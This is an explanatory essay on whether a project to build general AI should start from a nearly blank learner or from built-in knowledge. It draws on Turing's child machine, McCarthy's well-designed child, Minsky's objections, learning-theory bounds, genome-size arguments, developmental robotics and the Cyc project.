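# Blank Slate or Built-In Knowledge: Where a Project to Build General Artificial Intelligence Should Start

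## What it means to start blank or to start with knowledge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or translating French. Few researchers expect to program all of that work line by line, so nearly every plan includes learning. The plans differ over the *base system*, which is whatever the machine contains before learning begins. Some researchers favour a *blank-slate start*, in which the machine has a general learning method and as little knowledge of the world or the mind as they can manage. Others favour a *knowledge-rich start*, in which the builders supply much of what they already know about the world, human thinking, or both.

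The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces the disagreement over whether the mind starts blank to Plato, who argued that an unschooled slave boy already had knowledge of geometry, and to John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper filled in entirely by experience. Hardly anyone now defends either extreme. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, calls both false and places current positions on a continuum between them.

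Psychologists can only try to find out what is innate in children, meaning present without learning, whereas a builder of machines has to choose what to make innate. In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner treats this as a choice between two engineering methods. One is to program abstract concepts for particular subjects into the system by hand, and the other is to design general faculties that let the system extract those concepts itself.

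### What a builder can supply

Most of the systems in dispute are *neural networks*, programs made of many simple units, usually in layers, with numerical connection strengths between them. Training changes those strengths, called weights, in small steps to bring the network's output closer to what the trainer wants.

One thing the builder supplies is a learning method, the rule by which experience changes the system. *Reinforcement learning* is a large family of methods in which the system tries actions, receives a reward signal, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In *self-play*, the system does this by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no human opponents.

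The builder also supplies structure that favours some conclusions over others. Convolution, a standard layout for networks that process images, applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. The layout builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image, but it contains no facts about cats. A *prior*, or inductive bias, is anything in the base system that makes a learner favour some conclusions before it sees data.

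Finally, the builder can supply explicit content, such as the rules of a game, a dictionary, or the statement that an unsupported cup falls. Such content is also a prior because it makes some conclusions more likely than others, but it contains claims about a subject that someone could read and dispute.

Marcus similarly describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. On his account, a true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Buckner objects that almost no one believes in a slate this blank. Locke thought the mind started without content, but he also gave it a memory and the abilities to combine and compare its ideas. If critics hold blank-slate researchers to the stricter standard, they are arguing against a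 view that even Locke didn't hold.

### Why no learner starts empty

A learning system can start without explicit content, but it needs a learning method and some structure. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) helps to explain why by comparing experiments on pigeons and rats. B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a machine delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Each pigeon happened to be doing something when the food came, such as pecking or turning its head, and went on to do it more often. Rats that feel sick after eating a new food will avoid that food. But in John Garcia's experiments, rats that received an electric shock after eating did not learn to avoid the food, even after repeated trials. Nor did they learn to connect a sound with nausea. The rats behave as if they had a built-in assumption that food can cause sickness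 but not shocks, which protects them from the kind of accidental lesson the pigeons learned.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove that every learner needs some such assumption. Suppose a learner must label a set of objects "yes" or "no" and sees the correct labels for at most half of them. Every labelling of the rest is compatible with what it has seen, so whatever it guesses about an unseen object, half of those labellings contradict the guess. Averaged over all labellings, the learner gets at least a quarter of the whole set wrong, so on at least one labelling its expected error is a quarter or more. A different learner, with a prior that favoured that labelling, would have made no mistakes. No learner, therefore, succeeds at every task that some other learner can master, a result theorists call the no-free-lunch theorem.

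The theorem supports a knowledge-rich start less than it may seem to, because it averages over all labellings, and the vast majority of these have no pattern, whereas the world does. The proof excludes only a learner with no preferences at all, so a researcher who wants a nearly blank start can accept it and reply that a mild preference for regularity is enough.

In practice there are many of these preferences. Marcus lists some that builders of neural networks put in without calling them innate: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, what the inputs and outputs represent, the learning rule and the learning rate. The reward signal also belongs on the list.

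In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), the neuroscience-minded AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes the source of a system's useful behaviour from the complexity of its innate design. In machine learning, *learning from scratch* means training that starts from random settings, so the system's first outputs are garbage and become useful only as training proceeds. Such a system can still have an elaborate innate design, including its learning rules, its rules for producing an output, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as the speed of learning in each part. Byrnes says that a brain region with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts that the brain works that way.

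Byrnes imagines a bird born with the ability to judge whether a song is good, but not with the knowledge of how to sing one. It could find the right song by trial and error. The singing would be learned from scratch, but the song would still be innate in any ordinary sense, because the bird was born with the standard for judging it. Similarly, when a machine learns from a reward, whoever wrote the reward has already supplied part of the answer. So "blank" is a matter of degree, and a project that reports learning from scratch has described its initial weights but said little about the rest of its base system.

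### Knowledge about the world and knowledge about thinking

The fact that a cup falls when someone lets go of it is knowledge about the world. An account of how people store that fact, retrieve it when a cup is near the edge of a table, and sometimes fail to retrieve it in time is knowledge about cognition. A builder can supply either without the other. A database of a million everyday facts need not resemble human memory, and a faithful model of human memory can start out empty. Such models belong to the tradition of the *cognitive architecture*, a program that fixes the permanent parts of a mind, such as its memory systems and its cycle of decisions, usually based on human psychology.

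Human knowledge of either kind can enter a system by three routes:

| Route | Knowledge about the world | Knowledge about cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | A programmer enters the rule that unsupported objects fall | A programmer enters an equation for how memories fade with disuse |
| Fitted to records of human behaviour | A model trained on people's guesses about where a ball will land picks up some physics | A model trained on people's choices in experiments picks up their habits and errors |
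| Absorbed from human text | Stories and manuals mention many broken cups | People write down how they reason, what they forget and why they changed their minds |

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In *pretraining*, its first and longest stage of training, it learns from very large amounts of human-written text. Its weights start out random, so it learns from scratch. By the end of pretraining, the weights hold a great deal of information about cups and people, though no programmer entered any of it as a rule.

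Whether a language model counts as a blank start therefore depends on which stage of training one treats as the beginning. The company that pretrains the model starts with a network of random weights, while a team that later trains it further by reinforcement learning starts with a system that already contains much of what people have written down. A similar question arises about evolution. Some of Marcus's opponents say that evolution is a slow form of learning, so even innate knowledge came from experience. Marcus answers that this defines "learning" so broadly that it covers both sides of the argument. In his view, evolution is a way of producing machinery with prior knowledge in it, not an alternative to prior knowledge.

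Advocates of a knowledge-rich start often propose a fairly short list of things to build in. *Core knowledge* is the small set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists believe are innate in humans, largely because of experiments with infants. Marcus quotes the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who counts at least six systems: objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings, approximate number, geometry for navigation, and geometry for recognising things by shape.

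According to Buckner, the real disagreement is over how specialised the innate equipment is. An inborn detector that responds only to flies and controls only a flick of the tongue is highly specialised, while a memory that can record anything is general. Core knowledge falls well towards the general end, because expectations about objects or number apply almost everywhere. It is much less specialised than the concept of a carburettor, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor once suggested is innate. Buckner remarks that what one referee calls "slightly nativist" another could call "mostly empiricist".

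### What a prior saves and what it costs

The usual argument for building knowledge in is that it improves *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Theorists can calculate the improvement for one simplified kind of learner.

The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. It receives random examples with correct labels and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses, e the error rate the builder will tolerate, and d the tolerated chance of ending up with something worse. Zhang (2021), in *PAC learning*, gives the standard bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"):

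examples needed ≤ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d))

The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction e of cases. It fits a single random example with probability at most 1 − e, and m examples with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × exp(−em). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

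Let e and d both equal 0.05. With 2^100 hypotheses, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, the learner needs at most about 1,447 examples. If the builder knows enough about the subject to cut the list to 2^10, or 1,024, the maximum drops to about 199. Each halving of the list lowers the maximum by about 14 examples.

This arithmetic gives some support to both sides. By discarding all but a minuscule fraction of the hypotheses, the builder has reduced the bound by a factor of about seven, which helps little if examples are easy to get but a great deal if each one means a broken robot. A nearly blank learner can still succeed, however. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a list of every rule a programmer could write in a billion bits of C++ code, which excludes very little that anyone would want to learn. By the same formula, about 14 billion examples would be enough, a number that a simulator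 might supply but that is more than a child could encounter while growing up.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, not good forecasts. A network with a million weights, each stored in 64 bits, has a finite list of possible settings, so the formula applies. It gives about 890 million examples, but engineers routinely train networks of that size on far fewer. In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, Haussler (1986) measured a prior's strength more finely, by the largest number of cases that the available hypotheses can label in every possible way. This measure also works for some infinite lists of hypotheses. In *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* (2017), Haussler warns that both kinds of bounds are probably too pessimistic in practice.

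The formula also leaves out computing time. Some program of a billion bits may fit the examples perfectly, but nobody could find it by trying every program of that length. Narrowing the options does not always make the search easier, and a builder who does so can leave the learner with a harder problem. Haussler gives the example of rules that add up weighted features and answer "yes" above some threshold. An efficient method can find a rule that fits if any weights are allowed, but as far as anyone knows, the problem is intractable if the weights must be 0 or 1.

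The larger risk is that the builder wrongly excludes the true hypothesis. The bound assumes that the learner's hypotheses include it. If they don't, the learner can at best choose the least bad of them, and more examples will not reduce the error caused by the omission. Garcia's rats made this kind of error when they kept eating food that was followed by a shock.

A mistaken prior does less harm if it ranks hypotheses without excluding any. Suppose the builder gives each hypothesis a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the learner picks the heaviest hypothesis that fits the data. The same proof then works with ln(1/w) in place of ln|H|, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. If the builder gave the true hypothesis a weight of 1 in 2^10, about 199 examples are enough. If the builder thought it very implausible and gave it 1 in 2^1000, the learner needs at most about 13,900.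 Some finite number of examples is enough unless the true hypothesis has a weight of zero.

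## Turing's child machine and the reply that the child must be designed

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the programmable computer in 1936, proposed a nearly blank start because he thought it would save work. He made the proposal at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper best known for the Turing test. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. After defending the test against objections, Turing discussed how to build a machine that did well at it.

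### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing began with memory. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent, which was half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 digits, and parts of their machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he expected little trouble from the hardware and thought the hard part would be writing the program.

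Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program if they threw nothing away, and he wanted a faster method. With no days off, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, which is close to his guess of how much memory the machine would need.

Turing observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. A programmer who writes a child's mind instead of an adult's has to supply only the initial state, rather than the results of all three, and a teacher can do much of the rest. This saves labour only if the child's mind is much simpler than the adult's. Turing presumed that it was, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism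 would be small enough to program easily, but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He also assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing didn't expect to get the child right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would go faster, though, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. The final child's design would therefore contain much of what its builders had learned about learning, even if they had built in no facts.

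### Turing's own attempts at teaching

Turing had already tried to educate a machine on paper. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes the "unorganised machines" of Turing's 1948 report, which he imagined as largely random assemblies of standard parts. He conjectured that an infant's cortex was such a machine. His A-type was a random network of simple neuron-like units, and his B-type was a modified A-type that a teacher could train.

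Turing tried to teach a machine called the P-type, a computer with gaps in its program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent, until the program was complete. This was a simple form of what is now called reinforcement learning. Turing had no suitable computer, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person following the rules with pencil and paper.

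Turing found the results disappointing. In one procedure he let the machine run with the pain signal on continuously, and it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He wanted to turn it into a universal machine, one that can run any program. He thought this was probably possible, but not easy without a systematic external memory, and a P-type with such a memory would be more organised than an A-type. In 1950 he wrote only that he had taught a child machine "a few things" by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Jack Copeland, who introduces a reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this probably refers to the 1948 experiments. They may be the earliest trial of a nearly blank start, and Turing was already considering more structure.

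Turing also explained why rewards and punishments could be only part of an education. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments roughly limits how much information the pupil can receive. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. If each signal answers one yes-or-no question and all 26 letters are equally likely, a hundred letters require about 470 answers. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

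Turing left open how much the child should contain at the start. A builder could make it as simple as possible, or could build in a complete system of logical inference. In the second design, most of the memory would hold definitions and propositions, and each proposition would have a status, such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records that the teacher said this, combines it with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and concludes that the order is well established. Because the builder designed the machine to carry out well-established orders, it then starts the homework.

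Logic allows many different next steps, and Turing thought that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The machine would need further rules for choosing. It might get some from its teacher and work out others by induction. Turing considered this a legitimate version of the child-machine plan, although such a machine starts with much more than an empty notebook.

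### McCarthy's list of things to expect

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, spent much of his career on machines that reason by logic. In *Locke – The Unfinished Business* (McCarthy, 1979), he treated the blank slate as a question for experiment. A program that could use observation and reflection to learn what a person knows, without innate ideas, would vindicate Locke, but failure to find one would not refute him, because a cleverer researcher might still succeed. McCarthy proposed to count as innate only the sentences explicitly in the machine's memory at the start, and not the ideas the programmer had used in writing the program. He conceded that a sceptic could accuse him of sneaking knowledge in through the programmer's ideas.

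In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) later argued for building knowledge in openly, and asked which innate structures would be useful to a child or a robot, given what the world is like. For example, objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and they usually move continuously rather than jumping from place to place. A child that already interprets its sensations in terms of lasting objects has a much easier job than one that must discover that such objects exist.

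McCarthy gave a longer list in slides for a 2007 talk, also called *The Well-Designed Child* (McCarthy, 2007). The robot child should distinguish appearance from reality, recognise the parts of an object, and understand that actions have effects. It should expect objects to belong to kinds, such as lemons, whose members share properties it has not yet discovered. It should be able to work backwards from a goal, so that if doing A requires B, and B requires C, it starts with C. It should also be able to examine its own thinking, which McCarthy said children begin to do by age three.

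McCarthy's main argument was that sensations are a poor guide to the structure of the world. Eyes respond to surfaces, but objects have three dimensions. An object's appearance can change in a fraction of a second, while the object lasts for years. A learner that looks only for associations between sensations therefore has to search through patterns much less stable than the objects that cause them. McCarthy was willing to bet that inferring three-dimensional objects from a blank slate would take a long time, and in 2007 he didn't think any AI system had managed it.

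Curiosity needs direction for a similar reason. Sparks (2001), in *McCarthy*, quotes a passage from the paper in which McCarthy remarked that the saw marks on his office wall contained as much information, in the technical sense, as the facts about what was available for lunch. A child that sought information of any kind might study the wall. Sparks himself complained that the list omitted wanting, because he thought a child without innate wants would have no reason to interact with anything.

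McCarthy knew that he hadn't designed the child, and called his proposals for a logical version "just some ideas". But he did suggest a fair test, based on psychologists' finding that two-month-old babies seem to infer a collision hidden behind a screen. He challenged AI researchers to build a robot that could do the same. The builder could give the robot knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects, but not knowledge that combined the two.

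His explanation of past failures is less persuasive. Sparks quotes him as writing that attempts to build an artificial baby had "always failed", which he blamed on builders giving the baby nothing but its sensations. By his own reasoning of 1979, such failures cannot show that a blank start is impossible. We would expect the same failures if the computers were too small or the teaching too brief.

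### Why a learner might stop learning

Turing expected learning to speed up. Proudfoot quotes his hope for "a sort of snowball effect", in which each thing the machine learned would make the next one easier. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought instead that "baby machines" stall because they cannot invent new ways to represent what they learn.

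The form in which a system stores something, called a representation, affects what the system can do with it. A machine that stores only links between situations and responses can keep adding links, but it may have no way to store a plan or another person's motive. *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter with a section on whether anyone could build a baby machine, uses the example of Charles giving Joan a book. Physically, the book moves from his hand to hers. In terms of ownership, Joan now has permission to use it, and socially, Charles may be trying to please her. People switch between these views without starting again, and Minsky suspected that the brain has special machinery linking the corresponding parts of each view.

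Minsky also thought a child had a great deal to learn. Every normal child picks up millions of fragments of knowledge that adults find obvious, such as that you can pull something with a string but not push it. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, he wrote that a machine that truly learns by itself will need the kind of commonsense knowledge that even a small child has.

Minsky's objection also applies to McCarthy's child. A robot could begin with sound expectations about objects and people and still stall if it could represent what it learned only in the forms its builders had given it. Modern neural networks are a partial answer, because training produces internal features that no programmer specified. This shows that a machine can invent some of its own representations, but because the architecture usually stays fixed, these networks have not shown that a machine can invent every kind it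 will need.

### Chicks, deer and human babies

Biologists call a species *precocial* if its young are competent almost from the start, and *altricial* if they begin life helpless. Newly hatched chickens peck for food, and a newborn deer can run with the herd within hours. Human babies can do nothing comparable, yet they grow into adults with far more impressive mental skills. Sloman and Chappell, in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, use this contrast to ask which skills a builder should put into a robot and which the robot should learn.

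They list conditions that favour innate skills. An animal may have no opportunity to learn, as when a young blackcap, a small songbird, makes its first migration alone. A single mistake may kill it, as on the first flight from a nest on a cliff. Or learning may take too long, as it would for a wildebeest calf that has to keep up with the herd. Learning works better when mistakes do little harm and the environment varies. Grass is more predictable than fleeing prey, which may be why grazing animals tend to have competent young and hunters tend to have helpless ones. By the same reasoning, a flight-control system should start with most of its skills, while a robot that looks after elderly people will have to learn many of its own.

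Most species have a mixture of both kinds of skill. Sloman and Chappell propose that evolution also found a third option, in which the animal inherits an elaborate system for learning. On this view, a human baby has little specific knowledge of its surroundings, but it has abstract knowledge of how physical environments can differ and an urge to experiment with them. It plays without any reward, stores useful pieces of what it discovers, and combines them. For instance, once it can pick something up and can move its hand to its mouth, it can join the two into a new action.

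Stored combinations can make a search much shorter. Suppose a robot has ten basic actions and a task requires six of them in the right order. There are a million possible sequences. If the robot has already learned two three-step actions that together solve the task, it has twelve actions to choose from and needs only two, which leaves 144 sequences. Sloman and Chappell mention a small demonstration program that works this way. At first it gives up on difficult counting problems, but after practice on suitable easier ones it can suddenly solve them.

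This proposal partly answers Minsky, since the learner builds new units of thought out of old ones. It also differs from Turing's notebook, because the mechanism that builds them might be large and specialised. But Sloman and Chappell present the proposal as a set of conjectures and admit that they have said very little about how the mechanisms might work.

### How much a genome can hold

In the abstract of the 2008 journal version of his paper, McCarthy says that evolution has already done an important part of the learning a child needs to deal with objects, processes and other beings. The child gets the results of that learning largely through its genes, so the size of the genome limits what a child can inherit.

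The human genome contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes two bits to record because it has four possible values, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A list of the brain's wiring would have to record at least which cell each connection leads to, and picking one cell out of roughly 86 billion takes about 36 bits. The list would need some 3.6 × 10^15 bits, nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even a list with one bit per synapse would need about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

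Supporters of a blank start can conclude that most of the detail in an adult brain must come from outside the genes, with experience the obvious candidate. Turing made a similar point before anyone knew these numbers. Proudfoot reports that Turing thought his unorganised machines fitted well with genetics, because producing something like an A-type or B-type machine would not require a very complex system of genes.

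But the calculation rules out only a genome that lists every connection. Genes can also carry rules for growing connections, and a rule can be far shorter than a description of what it produces. In a network that uses convolution, a pattern detector three pixels wide and three high has nine weights. If the network applies it at a million positions, those nine numbers fix nine million connections. A brain could grow by similar rules, such as one that makes every cell of a certain type connect to its neighbours in the next layer. The newborn deer shows how much such rules can achieve, since its genome has no room for a wiring list either.

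Short rules can produce complex behaviour. Turing wrote a program that used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. But short rules cannot specify every possible way to wire a brain. A genome of 6.2 billion bits can distinguish at most 2^(6.2 billion) cases, a minute fraction of the possible wirings.

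The argument therefore rules out inheriting a large store of unrelated details, such as the vocabulary of French or the faces of everyone in a town, but not an expectation that objects persist, which applies to every object a child meets. Nobody knows how many bits of genetic instructions it would take to grow a brain with that expectation. By Turing's figures, the genome could hold three copies of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, or six programs of the size he thought sufficient for the imitation game. The space available for the brain is smaller, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and much of its DNA may have no function. Even so, the genome's size does not settle whether a child starts with core knowledge or with little more than a way to learn.

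### What happened when people built machine children

Programmers soon tried versions of Turing's idea. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program, which he described as a child machine, for a computer at Cambridge. It learned which shops in a simulated town stocked which goods, so it could go straight to the right shop when sent for something it had found before. In the 1960s Donald Michie, who had discussed child machines with Turing during the war, built a noughts-and-crosses player that improved with training, and his laboratory's Freddy robots learned to assemble a toy from blocks. Proudfoot presents all of these as descendants of Turing's proposal, though each could learn only within a narrow task.

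Turing had also considered giving the machine a body with cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting it roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He decided that this was too slow and impractical, but in 1950 he still recommended trying both a disembodied machine that played chess and one with good sense organs that learned English.

Rodney Brooks revived the idea of giving the machine a body at MIT in the 1990s. His robot Cog had a head, a torso, arms and hands, with cameras for eyes and an external computer for a brain. Gauges in its spine registered posture, and a rubber skin on its arm and hand registered touch. Many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys, so its engineers often didn't know quite what was going on inside it. Turing had expected the same of a child machine's teacher. Copeland wrote that researchers in the field saw Cog as a milestone,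 though the skills Proudfoot describes are those of a baby.

Cog's successors belong to *developmental robotics*, a field whose researchers try to build robots that acquire skills in roughly the order infants do. One successor, Javier Movellan's robot toddler Diego-san, learned to reach for objects and move them to its mouth. Movellan called this the very beginning of gesturing.

Stefik and Price (2023) report in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that projects to build such robots have typically stopped before what they call the Toddler Barrier, at about the level of a two-year-old, before speech becomes fluent. Their example of what lies beyond it is a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of packages and runs over to open the door. The child has to work out what his father wants, see that the plan will fail, and realise that he can help. Stefik and Price also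 describe a later Reading Barrier, which a machine would cross when it could learn from written sources with skill and some scepticism. They favour the developmental approach, so they had no motive to understate its results.

This record doesn't fit McCarthy's explanation very well. Builders in developmental robotics often draw on biology and psychology, for example by giving an arm a human range of motion or basing the control system on findings about the brain. Stefik and Price describe the approach as starting from a set of innate competences, which the builders may write by hand or copy from elsewhere. If projects with this much built in also stop before reaching the abilities of a two-year-old, then starting blank cannot be the only obstacle. Perhaps the builders put in the wrong things, or not enough. Minsky's prediction that baby machines stall fits better, though the same pattern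 would appear if the robots had too little experience.

There is reason to suspect that they had. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, Minsky said that no robot had the general physical competence of a two- or three-year-old. He partly blamed the use of real robots, which he said were usually broken or under repair and worked perhaps three hours a day. An experiment that took six weeks on a real robot might take five minutes in simulation, and twenty students could share one computer. A project that relies on a physical robot may therefore run out of time or money before anyone can tell whether its base system was good enough.

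Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of text, without an infancy. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, argue that these models therefore lack the core knowledge on which children build complex skills, and that this is why models that did well at high-level reasoning still failed at basic problems that people find intuitive. A shortage of the right training examples could also explain those failures. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same data, with core knowledge built into only some of them.

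## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

Turing proposed the child machine because he did not want to employ sixty programmers for fifty years. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, concluded in the early 1980s that labour on roughly that scale was unavoidable. In 1984 he started Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia"), a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that adults assume other adults have. It began at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and moved to its own firm, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. About fifty people worked on it for most of four decades.

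Lenat had started out building programs that learn. AM, his doctoral project, applied a few hundred rules of thumb about doing mathematics to about a hundred simple concepts and looked for interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of results that surprised him, then stopped producing new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb, but it too stopped producing new results after several thousand hours of computer time on half a dozen subjects. Lenat decided that his programs had known too little at the start, though he had hoped that the obstacle would be the one Minsky named, a lack of new representations.

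### Why hand-coding had to come first

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave the full argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They showed how knowledge can replace search using Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped build that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space allow 42,867,912 ways of joining the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut the number to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Adding rules for nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one structure. A computer 43 million times faster could have made up for the missing rules, but getting the rules from chemists was easier.

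Programs built this way, called expert systems, worked well within their speciality and failed abruptly outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases deciding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. A person facing an unfamiliar problem falls back on more general knowledge or finds an analogy in a distant subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a machine needs broad common sense as well as expertise, though they conceded they had less evidence for this than for the value of expertise.

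The case for writing common sense by hand is that a system learns almost nothing if it knows almost nothing. A learner makes sense of new things by relating them to what it already knows, so it learns at the edge of its knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected learning to speed up as knowledge accumulated, while people would go on adding knowledge by hand at a fairly steady rate. Hand-coding would therefore be faster at first, and learning would eventually overtake it.

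They drew these curves without numbers, but their planned output allows a rough calculation. They expected a team to write just under a million *frames*, each a record of what the system stores about one concept, in about a decade, or up to 100,000 a year. For learning to overtake the team at a million frames, the system would have to acquire one new frame a year for every ten it already had. If it acquired only one for every hundred, learning would not overtake the team until ten million frames. If it could not learn from its existing frames at all, learning would never overtake the team.

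Nobody had measured this rate. Lenat and Feigenbaum assumed that existing methods were good enough, and one of their hypotheses was that intelligent behaviour does not require some sophisticated, undiscovered way of reasoning.

An obvious objection to Cyc is that babies learn a great deal without a million written facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that newborn brains are "far from tabula rasae" because evolution has suited them to learning simple facts about the world, and the senses already pick out edges, shapes and motion. But this reply supports McCarthy's approach more than Cyc's, because it credits the child with well-designed machinery for learning, while Lenat's team was supplying a store of facts.

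The plan had three stages. People would first write a large, broad store of knowledge. The system would then know enough to learn faster by reading. Once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the first two stages might each take about a decade and would produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge. They described the whole programme as work for the coming three decades, ending around 2017, but saw suggestive evidence that it might be possible before 2000.

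### How Cyc stores and uses knowledge

Cyc's staff read ordinary texts to find what the writers had left out. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Every reader knows that the head is the horse's, and that "its roof" would mean the barn's. A staff member writes down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalizes each statement as far as it usually holds, for instance to "animals have heads".

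Without this widening, the team would have had to write separate statements that no moose is a mouse, no moose is a trout, and so on. Ten thousand kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs, too many to write by hand. The team pointed Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

Each entry, called an *assertion*, is a sentence in CycL, a logical language. Many databases use simpler forms, such as a link from Paris to France labelled "capital of". Lenat and Marcus think such forms are too weak to express what people routinely say. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king, not one mother. CycL can express the difference. It can also express beliefs about other people's beliefs, and statements about Cyc's own reasoning.

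A large store of assertions will contain contradictions, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lenat said in a 2021 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*, that his team needed about five years to accept that the whole store could not be consistent. They divided it into *contexts* and required consistency only within each one. Cyc can therefore say that Jedi exist in the Star Wars context and that they don't in the real-world context, without contradiction. Contexts also make assertions shorter, because those filed under 2023 need not each mention the year. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, along with rules about when a conclusion from one still holds in another.

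Even within a context, nearly all assertions hold only by default. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against an answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc chooses the argument that he speaks Basque, because living in Vitoria is more specific than being a Spaniard.

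A general theorem prover could derive conclusions from all of this one after another, but it is far too slow in practice, so Cyc uses many specialised reasoners, each with its own copy of the relevant knowledge in a convenient form. One handles chains of relations and stores the end results in advance, so it can find in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way, without going through Texas, the United States and the Earth. Another applies the quadratic formula. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

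The general prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. His team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. So the builders had to supply many ways of reasoning as well as the facts, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence in 1987 that a standard method would be enough.

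### One inference from start to finish

Lenat and Marcus work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Call the person p and the daughter d. The description of the scene states that d is p's daughter, that p sees her walking, and that she has never walked before. Six general rules connect the scene to the question:

1. A daughter is one of her parent's children, so d is p's child.
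2. People love their children, so p loves d.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so p knows that d is walking.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so d has accomplished something significant.
5. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so p is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so p is smiling.

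In logical notation, the second rule is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. To show that p is smiling, a theorem prover adds the statement that p is *not* smiling and combines statements two at a time until it derives a contradiction. Since it takes everything else as given, it rejects the added statement and concludes that p is smiling. The recorded steps explain the conclusion to anyone who asks why.

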